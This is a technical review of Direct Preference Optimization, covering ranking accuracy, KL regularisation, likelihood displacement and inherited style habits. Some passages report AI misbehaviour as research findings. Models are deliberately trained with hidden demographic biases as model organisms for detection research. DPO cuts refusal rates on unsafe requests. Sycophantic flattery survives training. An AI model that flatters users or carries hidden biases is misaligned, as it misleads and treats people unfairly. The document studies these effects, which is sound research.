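Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. Widely used preference-tuned models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60% on most of the datasets. On test pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between assistant replies, Zephyr scored 46.2% before DPO and 46.5% after it, while Tülu 2 went from 46.7% to 46.1%. One synthetic dataset was an exception. Zephyr scored 79.6% on it after DPO, but had already scored 78.9% before.

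Chosen responses are usually longer, which lowers their total probability, so scores below 50% don't mean that these models systematically prefer bad answers. With log-probabilities divided by length, the two Zephyr models scored 49.5% and 50.9% on HH-RLHF.

These comparisons can't show what DPO does to the pairs it trains on, since the public models may have been trained on other data. Chen and colleagues therefore ran supervised fine-tuning and then DPO on HH-RLHF, using GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with three random seeds each. They followed 1,000 training pairs and recorded which rankings changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

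In the most fully described run, which used Pythia 2.8B, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings when the validation loss reached its minimum, although the training loss had fallen steadily. Most of the improvement came from widening the margin on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly. At the best checkpoints of all three models, most of the correctly ranked pairs had been correct before DPO. The percentage comes from one seed of one model, and all the runs used the same dataset, so the pattern is better established than the exact figure.

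### What the exact optimum would do

If the KL penalty were the whole explanation, a perfectly optimised policy would also leave these rankings wrong. Suppose that a share α of labellers prefer the chosen response. Chen and colleagues show that both DPO and RLHF then have an optimum with the margin

m* = −c + ln( α / (1 − α) ) / β.

By the log-odds identity, a preference can overcome a reference log-ratio of up to the labellers' log-odds divided by β. At β = 0.1, this limit is about 11 nats when 75% of labellers share the preference, 22 nats when 90% do, and 69 nats when 99.9% do.

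Chen and colleagues estimated the best achievable accuracy using a validation set with four human votes per pair and values of β from 0.01 to 10. The median idealised accuracy was 99% for Zephyr 7B DPO, Tülu 2 DPO and Llama 2 7B Chat, and 93% for Gemma 7B IT. The actual models scored 40% to 42%. This suggests that the optimum would correct nearly all the ranking errors, but training stops far short of it.

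The calculation probably overstates how accurate the optimum is. It treats a unanimous vote of four people as odds of about 999 to 1, but if 75% of people prefer a response, four people chosen at random will all agree 32% of the time. The results at large β are also hard to reconcile with the formula. At β = 10, odds of 999 to 1 move the margin by only 0.7 nats, so the optimum should rank pairs almost exactly as the reference model does. Zephyr's SFT model ranks 41.5% of the pairs correctly, yet the lowest idealised accuracy reported for Zephyr at any β is 90%.

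Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) get a much less favourable result from the same formula in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, they calculate that the exact RLHF optimum prefers the rejected response in 45.5% of the pairs in a version of the UltraFeedback dataset. The reference margins had a standard deviation of 46.7 nats, while the reward term contributed only 0.20 nats on average.

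The disagreement with Chen and colleagues is mostly about the size of the rewards. A contribution of 0.20 nats at β = 0.1 means a reward lead of 0.02, which under the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to labellers choosing the preferred response 50.5% of the time. If labellers were that evenly divided, keeping the reference model's ranking would not be a serious failure. If their preferences are clearer, the rewards are on too small a scale and the 45.5% figure is too high. Assuming that the reference margins are roughly normally distributed, about 28% of the pairs would stay wrong at the optimum if each preference were shared by 90% of labellers, and about 6% if each had odds of 999 to 1. So the KL penalty can account for a substantial minority of uncorrected rankings when preferences are moderate, but for few when they are nearly unanimous.

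Yang and colleagues also conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives on the affected pairs, because RLHF has a finite optimum that may rank the rejected response higher, while DPO keeps increasing the margin in favour of the chosen one. They concede in an appendix that the algebra linking the two methods holds in every case. The objectives differ because their comparison gives RLHF a finite true reward but gives DPO a single label per pair, which it treats as certain. Trained on such labels, an unregularised reward model that could fit each pair separately would also increase the reward gap without limit. Chen and colleagues prove that both methods have the same optimum when given the true proportions of labellers who prefer each response. On some pairs that optimum ranks the rejected response higher, so matching RLHF exactly doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

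Most preference datasets record just one label per pair. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, show that DPO's margin can then grow without limit, but that flipping a share ε of the labels caps it at ln((1 − ε)/ε)/β. In their tests on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the final margin was 1,041 nats with clean labels and 114, 97 and 64 nats with 5%, 10% and 20% of labels flipped. At β = 0.1 the formula predicts caps of 29, 22 and 14 nats, so they had to fit a scaling constant of about 4.4 to match the measurements. Even so, the results show that with consistent labels the objective would eventually reverse any ranking, so something other than the KL penalty must be stopping it.

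### Training time and early stopping

One obstacle is that the lead grows only logarithmically with training time, according to Xu and colleagues' solution for a single pair trained on its own. By that solution, at β = 0.1, a pair with c = 50 takes about 56 times as long to reverse as a pair with c = 10, and a pair with c = 100 takes about 8,100 times as long. If the weight stayed at 0.5, these ratios would be 5 and 10.

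Developers train for much less time than that. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, most GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached their lowest validation loss after one pass through the data. Ranking accuracy on the training pairs improved substantially only long afterwards, when the models were already overfitting. More training can therefore reverse many of the rankings, and in that sense early stopping explains why DPO reverses so few.

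But training longer would not necessarily give a better model. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare responses Pythia generated during the first epoch with a baseline's. Ranking accuracy and the win rate rose together at first, but later in the epoch the win rate fell while accuracy and test loss kept improving. They suggest that fitting the preference pairs too closely damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

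### Clipping the reference margin

If fading weights are a major cause, removing the fading should correct many more rankings in the same training time. Yuan and colleagues tested this with a method called HyPO, which uses the ordinary DPO loss unless the reference model ranks a pair wrongly. In that case HyPO sets c to zero, so the loss depends only on the policy's margin, and the weight stays above 0.5 until the policy ranks the pair correctly.

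The best-controlled test trained DPO and HyPO from the same Llama-3-8B SFT model, with the same data, training settings and reference model. DPO ranked 55.9% of evaluation pairs correctly and HyPO ranked 60.4%, with practically no difference in training time. A judge model rated HyPO's responses above DPO's in 56% of comparisons.

This is good evidence that premature satisfaction is real but isn't the main problem. HyPO removes the effect from every pair that the reference model ranks wrongly, yet the trained model still ranks about 40% of the evaluation pairs wrongly.

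HyPO's improvement over DPO is larger in the main benchmark results, averaging 41.2% in relative terms across four models. But those results also depend on two other changes. The reference model has already had preference training, and the policy must achieve an extra margin of 10 nats on every pair. When Yuan and colleagues removed both changes from the Llama-3 models, HyPO kept about 4.7 points of its 8.9-point advantage over DPO. Clipping is still needed with a better reference model, since the stronger one ranked about 45% of the training pairs wrongly.

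Yang and colleagues obtained a weaker result for clipping. Their method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a required margin to each pair, calculated from the reference model's probabilities. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of a GPT-4 model, CPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 34.0%, compared with 23.9% for DPO with a clipped reference. Yang and colleagues give no score for ordinary DPO from the same judge, so the comparison doesn't show whether clipping helped. In their main experiment, which used an earlier judge, CPO beat ordinary DPO by only 1.5 points, 26.6% to 25.1%.

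In another test, Yang and colleagues made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data, then ran DPO and CPO on the rest. DPO's win rate was between 15% and 17%, and CPO's was between 24% and 28%. This shows that an added margin helps when the starting point is poor. The test can't isolate the effect of the reference log-ratio, because the policy also started from the weakened model.

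Reversing more of the reference model's rankings is an improvement only if the labels are right. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that when a label is wrong and the reference model correctly ranks the two responses the other way, HyPO trains harder on that label than DPO would. In such cases the reference log-ratio helps protect against the wrong label, but a rule based only on the log-ratio's sign can't distinguish them from cases where the reference model is wrong.

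### Pairs that move the wrong way

In one of the hardest pairs from Chen and colleagues' Pythia experiments, a user says they will check a website's reviews of VPN services. The chosen response is a long paragraph of advice, and the rejected response is "You're welcome." The reference log-ratio is 457.6 nats, so at β = 0.1 the loss on this pair would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ for the ranking to reverse.

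At the best checkpoint, the loss on this pair averaged 3.05, up from 0.693 at the start, so the policy favoured the rejected response even more strongly than the reference model did. A fading gradient can't explain this, because a loss of 3.05 corresponds to a gradient weight of about 0.95. Two other very hard pairs ended with losses of 2.2 and 0.95. All three pairs had larger gradient weights than at the start, yet their margins had moved the wrong way.

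DPO seldom reverses the reference model's rankings, probably because all pairs share the same parameters. Xu and colleagues write the change in one pair's margin as a weighted sum of contributions from every pair in the data. A contribution is positive when the two pairs' gradients point in similar directions and negative when they conflict. Sharing parameters can therefore help margins grow as well as hold them back. In one clean-label run, the average margin reached 1,540 nats after 2,000 steps, far more than the formula for an isolated pair allows. That experiment used mathematics problems, where many pairs may have similar gradients. HH-RLHF covers open-ended conversation, where the preferred response is sometimes the longer one and sometimes the shorter, so gradients may conflict more often.

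Length makes such conflicts worse. If updates from other pairs reduce the log-probability of typical tokens by 0.2 nats each, a 150-token answer loses 30 nats and a three-token reply loses 0.6. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that when two responses differ greatly in length, length dominates the margin and obscures the difference in quality. A large c often means only that a good answer is long. A policy can give helpful answers nearly every time without assigning one particular 150-word paragraph a higher probability than "You're welcome", so there is little reason to want that ranking. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality.

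A policy that can't fit all the pairs at once also has to compromise, and the compromise depends on how often each pair is compared. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with one adjustable parameter. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gave the best response the highest probability, 0.48. When 50 of the 60 comparisons were between the other two responses, the best response got the lowest probability, 0.21. Language models have billions of parameters, so this exact limitation may not matter for them, but a short training run also forces some compromise between pairs.

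When labellers clearly agree, the evidence suggests that optimisation and early stopping do more than the location of the optimum to keep DPO from reversing the reference model's rankings. The reference log-ratio still matters during training because it determines how far the policy has to move and how much the gradient weight shrinks as it moves. When labellers disagree, the KL-penalised optimum itself keeps many of the reference model's rankings.

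### Responses the reference model would never give

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that DPO cannot teach a response outside the reference model's support at all, in *P²-DPO*, a paper on vision-language models that describe things not in an image. They first argue that the KL divergence becomes infinite as the reference probability of the chosen response approaches zero. They then argue that the response's implicit reward also goes to infinity, so the pair's weight falls to zero and it contributes no gradient.

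The second argument fails at the start of training. The policy still matches the reference model then, so every response with non-zero probability has an implicit reward of zero, however improbable it is, and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues take a limit in which the reference probability shrinks while the policy's probability stays fixed, which describes a policy that has already learned the response.

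An earlier paper on the same kind of model, *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), correctly explains that the two log-ratios cancel at first, even when the chosen response is extremely improbable, and that the gradient vanishes only later, as the policy moves away from the reference model.

If β = 0.1 and c = 60, for example, the chosen response is e⁶⁰ times less likely than the rejected one under the reference model. The weight doesn't fall to 1% until the policy's lead reaches 46 nats. By then, training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by about 10²⁰, but the ranking hasn't reversed, because the chosen response is still about a million times less likely.

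The argument from infinite KL divergence applies only to responses with a probability of exactly zero. For rare responses, DPO has an advantage over reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples, because DPO's dataset supplies these responses and the policy would seldom generate them.

Zhang and colleagues propose that the model generate its own preference pairs. A better reason to do so than the one they give is that such pairs contain fewer large ranking errors for DPO to reverse, so the weight shrinks less before the policy ranks them correctly. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) compared the original UltraFeedback responses with new ones sampled from the model being trained. With the new responses, the reference margins were closer to zero on average and less spread out.

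## When DPO drifts away from its reference model

DPO reverses few of the reference model's rankings, yet it can move a policy much further from the reference model than its derivation suggests. The KL penalty in RLHF is an average over responses that the policy produces. DPO's loss contains the same β and reference model, but it applies them only to the two responses in each pair and does not directly limit the probability of any other response.

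### Implicit and measured KL

Suppose a question has three possible answers, "No", "Never" and "Yes", and in the only preference pair, "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected. The table shows two policies that both raise the odds of "No" against "Never" from 1:1 to 9:1.

| | No | Never | Yes | DPO loss at β = 0.1 | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.693 | 0 |
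| Policy 1 | 81% | 9% | 10% | 0.589 | 0.33 nats |
| Policy 2 | 9% | 1% | 90% | 0.589 | 1.79 nats |

The loss is the same for both policies because it depends only on the odds within the pair. If the reference model gave "Yes" a probability of one in a million and split the rest evenly, the second policy's KL divergence from the reference would be about 12 nats. If the reference gave "Yes" no probability at all, the divergence would be infinite and the loss would still be 0.589.

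This doesn't contradict the derivation of DPO. If the data also compared "Yes" with the other two answers, the three sets of odds would fix all three probabilities. But no dataset compares every response a language model could give. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO can reliably find the optimal policy only if the reference model's samples cover everything that any candidate policy might produce. RLHF needs this coverage only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model, because it measures the divergence on the policy's own samples. They also prove that a policy trained with DPO can have an infinite divergence from its reference model.

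*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* objects that Song and colleagues show only that such a policy is compatible with the data, and that DPO may never produce it. The objection is fair because training starts at the reference model, and nothing in the table explains why probability should move to "Yes".

Song and colleagues propose HyPO, a hybrid method that keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples from the policy. (It is unrelated to the clipping method of the same name.) The samples don't have to be scored, so HyPO needs no reward model. On a summarisation task, it had a higher win rate than DPO, as judged by GPT-4, and a lower KL divergence from the reference model.

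The loss covers only the recorded pairs, so it is also a poor measure of the quality of the policy's outputs. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) show in *Preference learning made easy* that a lower DPO loss doesn't necessarily mean a higher win rate, and they recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate instead. They don't conclude that developers should abandon DPO, because methods that optimise win rate directly did worse in practice than their theory predicts, mainly because they are hard to optimise.

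### Near-certain preferences

Even within a pair, β can fail to keep the policy close to the reference model. Azar and colleagues made this criticism in 2023 when they proposed IPO, a DPO variant that sets a fixed target for the policy's margin over the reference model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarises the criticism by saying that DPO overfits when preferences are certain or nearly so, and the KL term stops having an effect.

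The argument starts from a more general objective, in which the policy maximises the average of Ψ(p) minus the usual KL penalty. Here p is the probability that a labeller prefers the policy's response to one drawn from a fixed distribution, and Ψ is an increasing function. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that RLHF and DPO set Ψ(p) to the log-odds of p, while IPO sets it to p itself.

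Under DPO's log-odds objective, raising the preference probability p from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. Under IPO, the same two changes add 0.1 and 0.009. The log-odds grow without limit as p approaches 100%. At 100%, no finite β can stop the optimal policy from giving the losing response zero probability, however likely that response was under the reference model.

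Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so every preference appears certain. β then affects how quickly a pair's gradient fades, but it no longer sets a point at which the policy should stop moving away from the reference model.

IPO's target does set such a point. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. But, as *Preference as Reward* points out, IPO also controls only the odds within each pair, so the two policies in the table also have the same IPO loss. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives an explicit formula for IPO's optimum, but assumes that every possible response has some chance of being sampled for the comparisons.

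### When the chosen response becomes less likely

DPO's loss falls whenever the chosen response's probability rises relative to the rejected one's, even if both probabilities fall. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

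In experiments with a single prompt and one-token answers, DPO lowered the probability of the preferred answer, in one case raising an answer with the opposite meaning and in another raising answers with the same meaning. The models had brief supervised training before DPO, and the prompt asked whether they agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes".

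The cause is how a language model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a vector called the hidden state, and a token's score is the inner product of the hidden state and the token's own vector. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. If the two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may align better with a third word's vector than with either of theirs.

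A two-dimensional example shows the mechanism that the table lacked. Suppose the vectors are (−2, 1) for "No", (−3, 0) for "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes". The difference between the first two is (1, 1). Adding s times this difference to the hidden state changes the score of "No" by −s, of "Never" by −3s and of "Yes" by +3s. Starting from the reference model in the table, a move with s = 1.1 raises the odds of "No" against "Never" to 9:1, as the loss requires, but it also reduces the probability of "No" from 45% to 5% and raises that of "Yes" from 10% to 94%.

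For longer responses, Razin and colleagues compute a similarity score from the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with a different level of similarity in each group. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with more similar pairs, and gained probability in the least similar groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a predictor, did not predict this drop in probability.

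They then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often, using pairs of each model's own responses with refusals preferred. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. DPO reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, and rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses prevented the drop. Adding a supervised loss also prevented it, but refusal rates were lower than with filtering.

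A drop in the probability of chosen responses can be harmless or even desirable. Song and colleagues argue that it is desirable when the dataset contains only mediocre responses and the model generalises from them to better ones. Razin and colleagues accept that it is often benign in general instruction tuning. Developers therefore need to read what the policy now writes to judge whether the drop is harmful, because they can't determine this from the loss or the probabilities of the recorded responses.

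### When the model cannot fit the preferences

The explanations so far involve incomplete data or the path training takes. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator* shows that DPO can fail even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation if the policy can't represent the right answer.

Its example, mentioned earlier, has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. A positive θ therefore favours the first response at the expense of the second, which is the best. If most comparisons are between the first response and the third, DPO fits them by making θ positive.

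In the earlier case, where 50 of 60 comparisons were on that pair and the best response came last, DPO's optimum at β = 1 is θ = 0.40, which lowers the expected reward from 1.00 under the reference model to 0.90. RLHF with the true rewards would choose θ = −1.0 from the same restricted set of policies, for an expected reward of 1.42. With accurate rewards, RLHF can't do worse than the reference model, because it could leave θ at zero. DPO lowers the reward even though the reference model gives every response ample probability, so the coverage that Song and colleagues require isn't enough to make DPO safe.

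The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds a trainable offset to each response's implicit reward during training. The offsets absorb the part of the preferences that the policy can't represent. To stop them absorbing all of the preferences, AuxDPO allows only offsets that would not change RLHF's first step away from the reference model if they were added to the reward. In the example, the first two responses must therefore have equal offsets. Offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 plus implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 reproduce the true rewards exactly. The policy then has θ = −0.5 and an expected reward of 1.20, however often each pair is compared. This is below RLHF's 1.42 because AuxDPO relies on an approximation that is accurate only when β is large.

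In the paper's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 25.4% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, before training. After training on general chat preferences, it scored 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. These gains are large, but they don't show that misspecification held DPO back. Better evidence comes from runs that trained only a small part of the network, where the policy is most restricted. AuxDPO also did significantly better than DPO in those runs.

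### Replacing KL with χ²

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak even when the policy maximises the penalised objective exactly. A reward learned from the reference model's samples is least reliable for responses that the reference model rarely gives. If a policy makes such a response a million times more likely, the KL penalty for it grows only with the logarithm of that ratio, about 13.8, while the χ² divergence grows with the ratio itself.

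χPO changes one line of DPO. It replaces ln z with z + ln z, where z is the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. This corresponds to penalising the χ² divergence as well as the KL divergence. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimum under the KL penalty alone can make a response up to about 22,000 times more likely than under the reference model. Adding the χ² penalty lowers that limit to roughly 11 times.

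In an example from the paper, one safe response has a true reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of one half. Two rare responses, each with a reference probability of 0.5%, have true rewards of 1 and 0, and all other responses have a reward of 0. About 13% of datasets of 100 preference pairs will contain neither rare response. The learned reward may then rank the two the wrong way round, because there is no data on which is better. If it does, DPO at β = 0.1 gives the worthless rare response 60% of the probability and achieves a true expected reward of 0.20, below the reference model's 0.26. χPO gives that response 3% and achieves 0.47. Under DPO, every response in the data also loses probability, so this is another way likelihood displacement can occur.

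Huang and colleagues prove that χPO performs nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well, and that the gap shrinks as one over the square root of the number of preference pairs. DPO lacks this guarantee because its error depends on how well the data covers the worst-covered policy it might choose. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, pairs sampled from the reference model, a policy class that contains the optimum, and a bound on implicit rewards for all responses, including those that appear in no pair. The best β also depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance.

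χPO's loss still doesn't include "Yes" in the first example, but it does distinguish the two policies. At β = 0.1 it is 0.52 for the first and 0.58 for the second, because the extra z term favours keeping the chosen response likely. The cost is that good changes become harder too. In the medical example, where a direct answer has a reward lead of 0.2, the optimum at β = 0.1 reduces disclaimers from 90% to 80%, compared with 55% under KL alone.

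### Does the reference model explain what DPO preserves?

Despite these failures, DPO often damages a model's other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does, and the implicit KL constraint is a plausible reason. In October 2026, Wang, Bau and Wallace tested this in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to show demographic biases when answering medical questions, to study methods for detecting such flaws. Among runs that successfully instilled a bias, DPO preserved more of the model's general medical accuracy than supervised fine-tuning did, by 10 to 17% of the original accuracy.

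They then added an explicit KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 to supervised training. This changed medical accuracy by +1.5%, +0.2% and −0.9% of the original level for the three biases, while DPO's advantage in the same comparison was 9 to 12%. If anchoring to the original model explained that advantage, the penalty should have closed much of the gap. The penalty did seem to help instil two of the biases, each of which had three successful runs with it and one without.

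The result counts against a simple KL explanation but is inconclusive. For two of the biases, the comparison relies on a single successful run without the penalty. The experiments tested only one coefficient, and the training responses were only answer choices. DPO also used learning rates about ten times lower, which could itself explain much of the difference.

Wang and colleagues added a term to standard DPO that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. Without this term, 43% of responses for the age bias and 70% for the race bias contained no readable answer, compared with under 2% with it. At higher learning rates, models repeated a single token or stopped after a few words. None of the preference pairs trained them to do this, and β = 0.05 in the loss did not prevent it.

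### Too sticky on the pairs, too loose elsewhere

DPO's loss depends only on how much more strongly the model favours the preferred response over the rejected one than the reference model does. As a result, DPO can change too little on its pairs and too much elsewhere. The gradient can fade while the model still ranks the rejected response higher, and both responses can become less likely as probability moves to responses that the loss doesn't include.

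Adjusting β doesn't fix both drift and wrongly ranked pairs, so they need separate remedies. A larger β makes the gradient fade at a smaller lead, which indirectly limits drift but leaves more rankings unreversed, and a smaller β does the opposite. Clipping the reference margin helps with wrongly ranked pairs. Limiting drift requires a KL penalty measured on the policy's own samples, or at least a term that keeps the chosen response likely.

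## Length, format and other habits of style

Models trained on preferences often write long answers full of bold text, bullet points and tables. The KL penalty is one possible cause, since it discourages a policy from dropping any habit its reference model had. The preference data may also favour these habits, or training may amplify a slight preference for them.

### Three sources of a habit

Suppose the reference model uses emojis in 10% of its answers. If labellers don't care about emojis, the best KL-penalised policy also uses them in 10%, because it keeps the reference model's odds between answers with equal rewards.

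Suppose the reference model uses emojis in about 10% of its answers and, when only one answer in a pair has emojis, labellers choose it 60% of the time. The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds by the labellers' odds (1.5) raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the emoji rate rises to 14%, which fairly reflects a mild preference. At β = 0.1, it rises to 86%, and most of that increase is exaggeration.

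| Emoji rate under the reference model | Labellers split 50/50 | Split 60/40, β = 1 | Split 60/40, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.5% | 37% |
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 86% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 98% |

Experiments could separate these sources of a stylistic habit. Training on the same data with a different reference model would show how much of the habit is inherited from the reference model. Keeping the reference model and balancing the data for style would show how much comes from the data, and varying β would show how much training exaggerates the habit.

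The first experiment is hard to do cleanly because the policy normally starts as a copy of the reference model. Replacing the reference therefore also changes the starting point, and a habit might survive only because training was short. A clean test would keep the same starting policy and replace only the reference. *Pre-DPO* (2025) does this to improve performance. It runs DPO once, takes the result as the new reference model, and trains the original starting policy again. No published study seems to have made this swap to measure style. The evidence on balancing the data is much better.

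### How style enters the first update

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyse DPO for a simple policy that scores each response by a weighted sum of its features. Some features determine quality, while others, which they call spurious, only correlate with it in the training data, as length or politeness might.

Since all pairs start with equal gradient weight, the first update changes a style feature's weight in proportion to the average difference in that feature between chosen and rejected responses. If margins stay small and style is uncorrelated with quality, the total change by the end of training is

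(2/β) × (average difference) / (average squared difference).

Suppose emojis appear only in the chosen response in 12% of pairs and only in the rejected response in 8%. The average difference in emoji use (chosen minus rejected) is 0.04 and the average squared difference is 0.20, so at β = 0.1 the weight rises by 4.0. The exact optimum for this 60/40 split adds 4.05 to the log-odds.

The formula gives a change from the reference model, so the policy's final weight on emojis is the reference model's weight plus whatever the data add. All three sources therefore appear in the same sum.

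Balancing the number of emojis isn't always enough, because Moya and colleagues show that a style feature can gain or lose weight through its correlation with quality even if its average difference is zero. More data of the same kind doesn't help either, because the optimum depends on the style feature. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related result without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. In their analysis, DPO's optimum raises the reference model's probabilities where chosen responses are more common than rejected ones.

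In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) used preference data to train a small adapter that could change a language model's behaviour only by adjusting internal features that correspond to recognisable concepts. The adapter relied disproportionately on features for style and formatting compared with features for concepts such as honesty. This suggests that the preference objective itself rewards presentation, although style features may simply be easier to adjust.

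### Bold text, emojis and tables in the Dolci data

The clearest evidence on formatting comes from Dolci, the open dataset used to train OLMo 3. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's supervised examples, then ran DPO on its roughly 260,000 preference pairs.

Before DPO training, one study measured which internal features were more active on the chosen responses in the preference pairs than on the rejected ones. These differences predicted how the model's own responses would change after DPO, with an R² of 0.9 across groups of features.

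They then counted bold text, em dashes, emojis, horizontal rules and tables in the model's answers. DPO had made this formatting more common than in the supervised model. To try to prevent the increase, they repeated DPO from the same supervised model with various corrections. The two kinds that worked best were excluding the tokens that carried the style from training and subtracting a style score from the reward. The best versions brought formatting back to roughly the supervised model's rate with little loss of accuracy on standard benchmarks.

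This is close to the experiment with style-balanced data, and it attributes the increase in formatting to the preference pairs. It doesn't explain the formatting that the supervised model already had. Bhalla and colleagues count a return to the supervised model's rate as full recovery, so full recovery would still leave that formatting in place.

Correcting for one kind of formatting usually also reduced the others, apparently because many of the detectors responded to a general "formatted answer" style. Detectors built from narrower internal features had fewer side effects but removed less formatting overall.

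The supervised model already scored high on tests of sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user, and DPO changed the scores only slightly. Penalising sycophancy during DPO brought it back to about the supervised model's level but no lower, even when the penalty was strong enough to damage accuracy. By contrast, the researchers could greatly increase playfulness by rewarding it. Apart from a cluster of physics questions, they found few clearly sycophantic responses in the preference data. The theory of inheritance predicts that sycophancy would be hard to remove, because the reference model already had the habit and the preference pairs contained little information about it.

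In another experiment, Bhalla and colleagues deliberately taught models new traits, such as working the word "goblin" into explanations. They altered about 5% of the preference pairs, but also had to either put the trait into about 5% of the supervised examples or lower β and raise the learning rate. The second option harmed other abilities. This shows that what the supervised model already does affects what DPO can teach. The experiment can't separate the reference model's influence from that of the starting policy, because the supervised model was both.

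### Length

Length was the first style bias that researchers studied closely in DPO. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) added a margin to the DPO loss based on the difference in length between the two responses. The margin accounts for part of the preference, so training pushes the policy less toward longer responses.

Labellers' preferences may not be the only reason a policy becomes long-winded. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that DPO's optimisation is itself sensitive to length, because longer responses give the loss more token probabilities to change. The paper's proposed correction reduces the influence of the extra length. It shortened outputs by 10% to 40% while improving performance, so the extra length was probably exaggeration by DPO rather than something labellers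 wanted.

These studies concern the loss and the data. They do not show how much of a model's verbosity comes from its reference model, because a length margin has no effect on a pair of equally long responses.

### Style-Debiased DPO

In some datasets, nearly every pair has the same difference in style because the chosen and rejected responses come from different sources. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) studies such a case. The researchers trained models on synthetic text containing new facts, then used DPO to help the models recall those facts. The chosen response was a prepared answer and the rejected one was the model's own attempt, so the two differed in length, format and phrasing even when both were correct.

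The rejected responses were sampled from the reference model, and most of them were correct. About two thirds had the facts right on questions about stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, and 85% did on AToKE, a test of facts that change over time. Standard DPO lowers the probability of all these responses, so it penalises correct knowledge along with the model's usual way of expressing it. These preference data therefore push the policy away from the reference model's style.

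The proposed method, SD-DPO, treats a pair's contribution to the first gradient step as the sum of a factual part and a style part, and assumes that the style part is the same in every pair. A judge model decides whether the rejected response is factually wrong. If it is, the pair keeps its usual direction. If the responses differ only in style, SD-DPO reverses the preference and multiplies the pair's loss by

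w = p / (1 − p),

where p is the share of pairs with a factual error.

With two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, for example, p is 0.4 and w is 2/3. Standard DPO adds five units of style and two of fact. SD-DPO adds two units of style from the factual pairs, but the three reversed pairs cancel them by subtracting 3 × 2/3 = 2, which leaves only the factual signal. Discarding the style-only pairs would leave two units of style, because the factual pairs also differ in style.

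The best checkpoints gave these results on QuALITY, where the model answers multiple-choice questions without seeing the story:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 56.2% |
| Standard DPO, original settings | 52.8% |
| Standard DPO, best learning rate | 56.5% |
| SamPO, which corrects for length only | 57.3% |
| SD-DPO | 59.2% |

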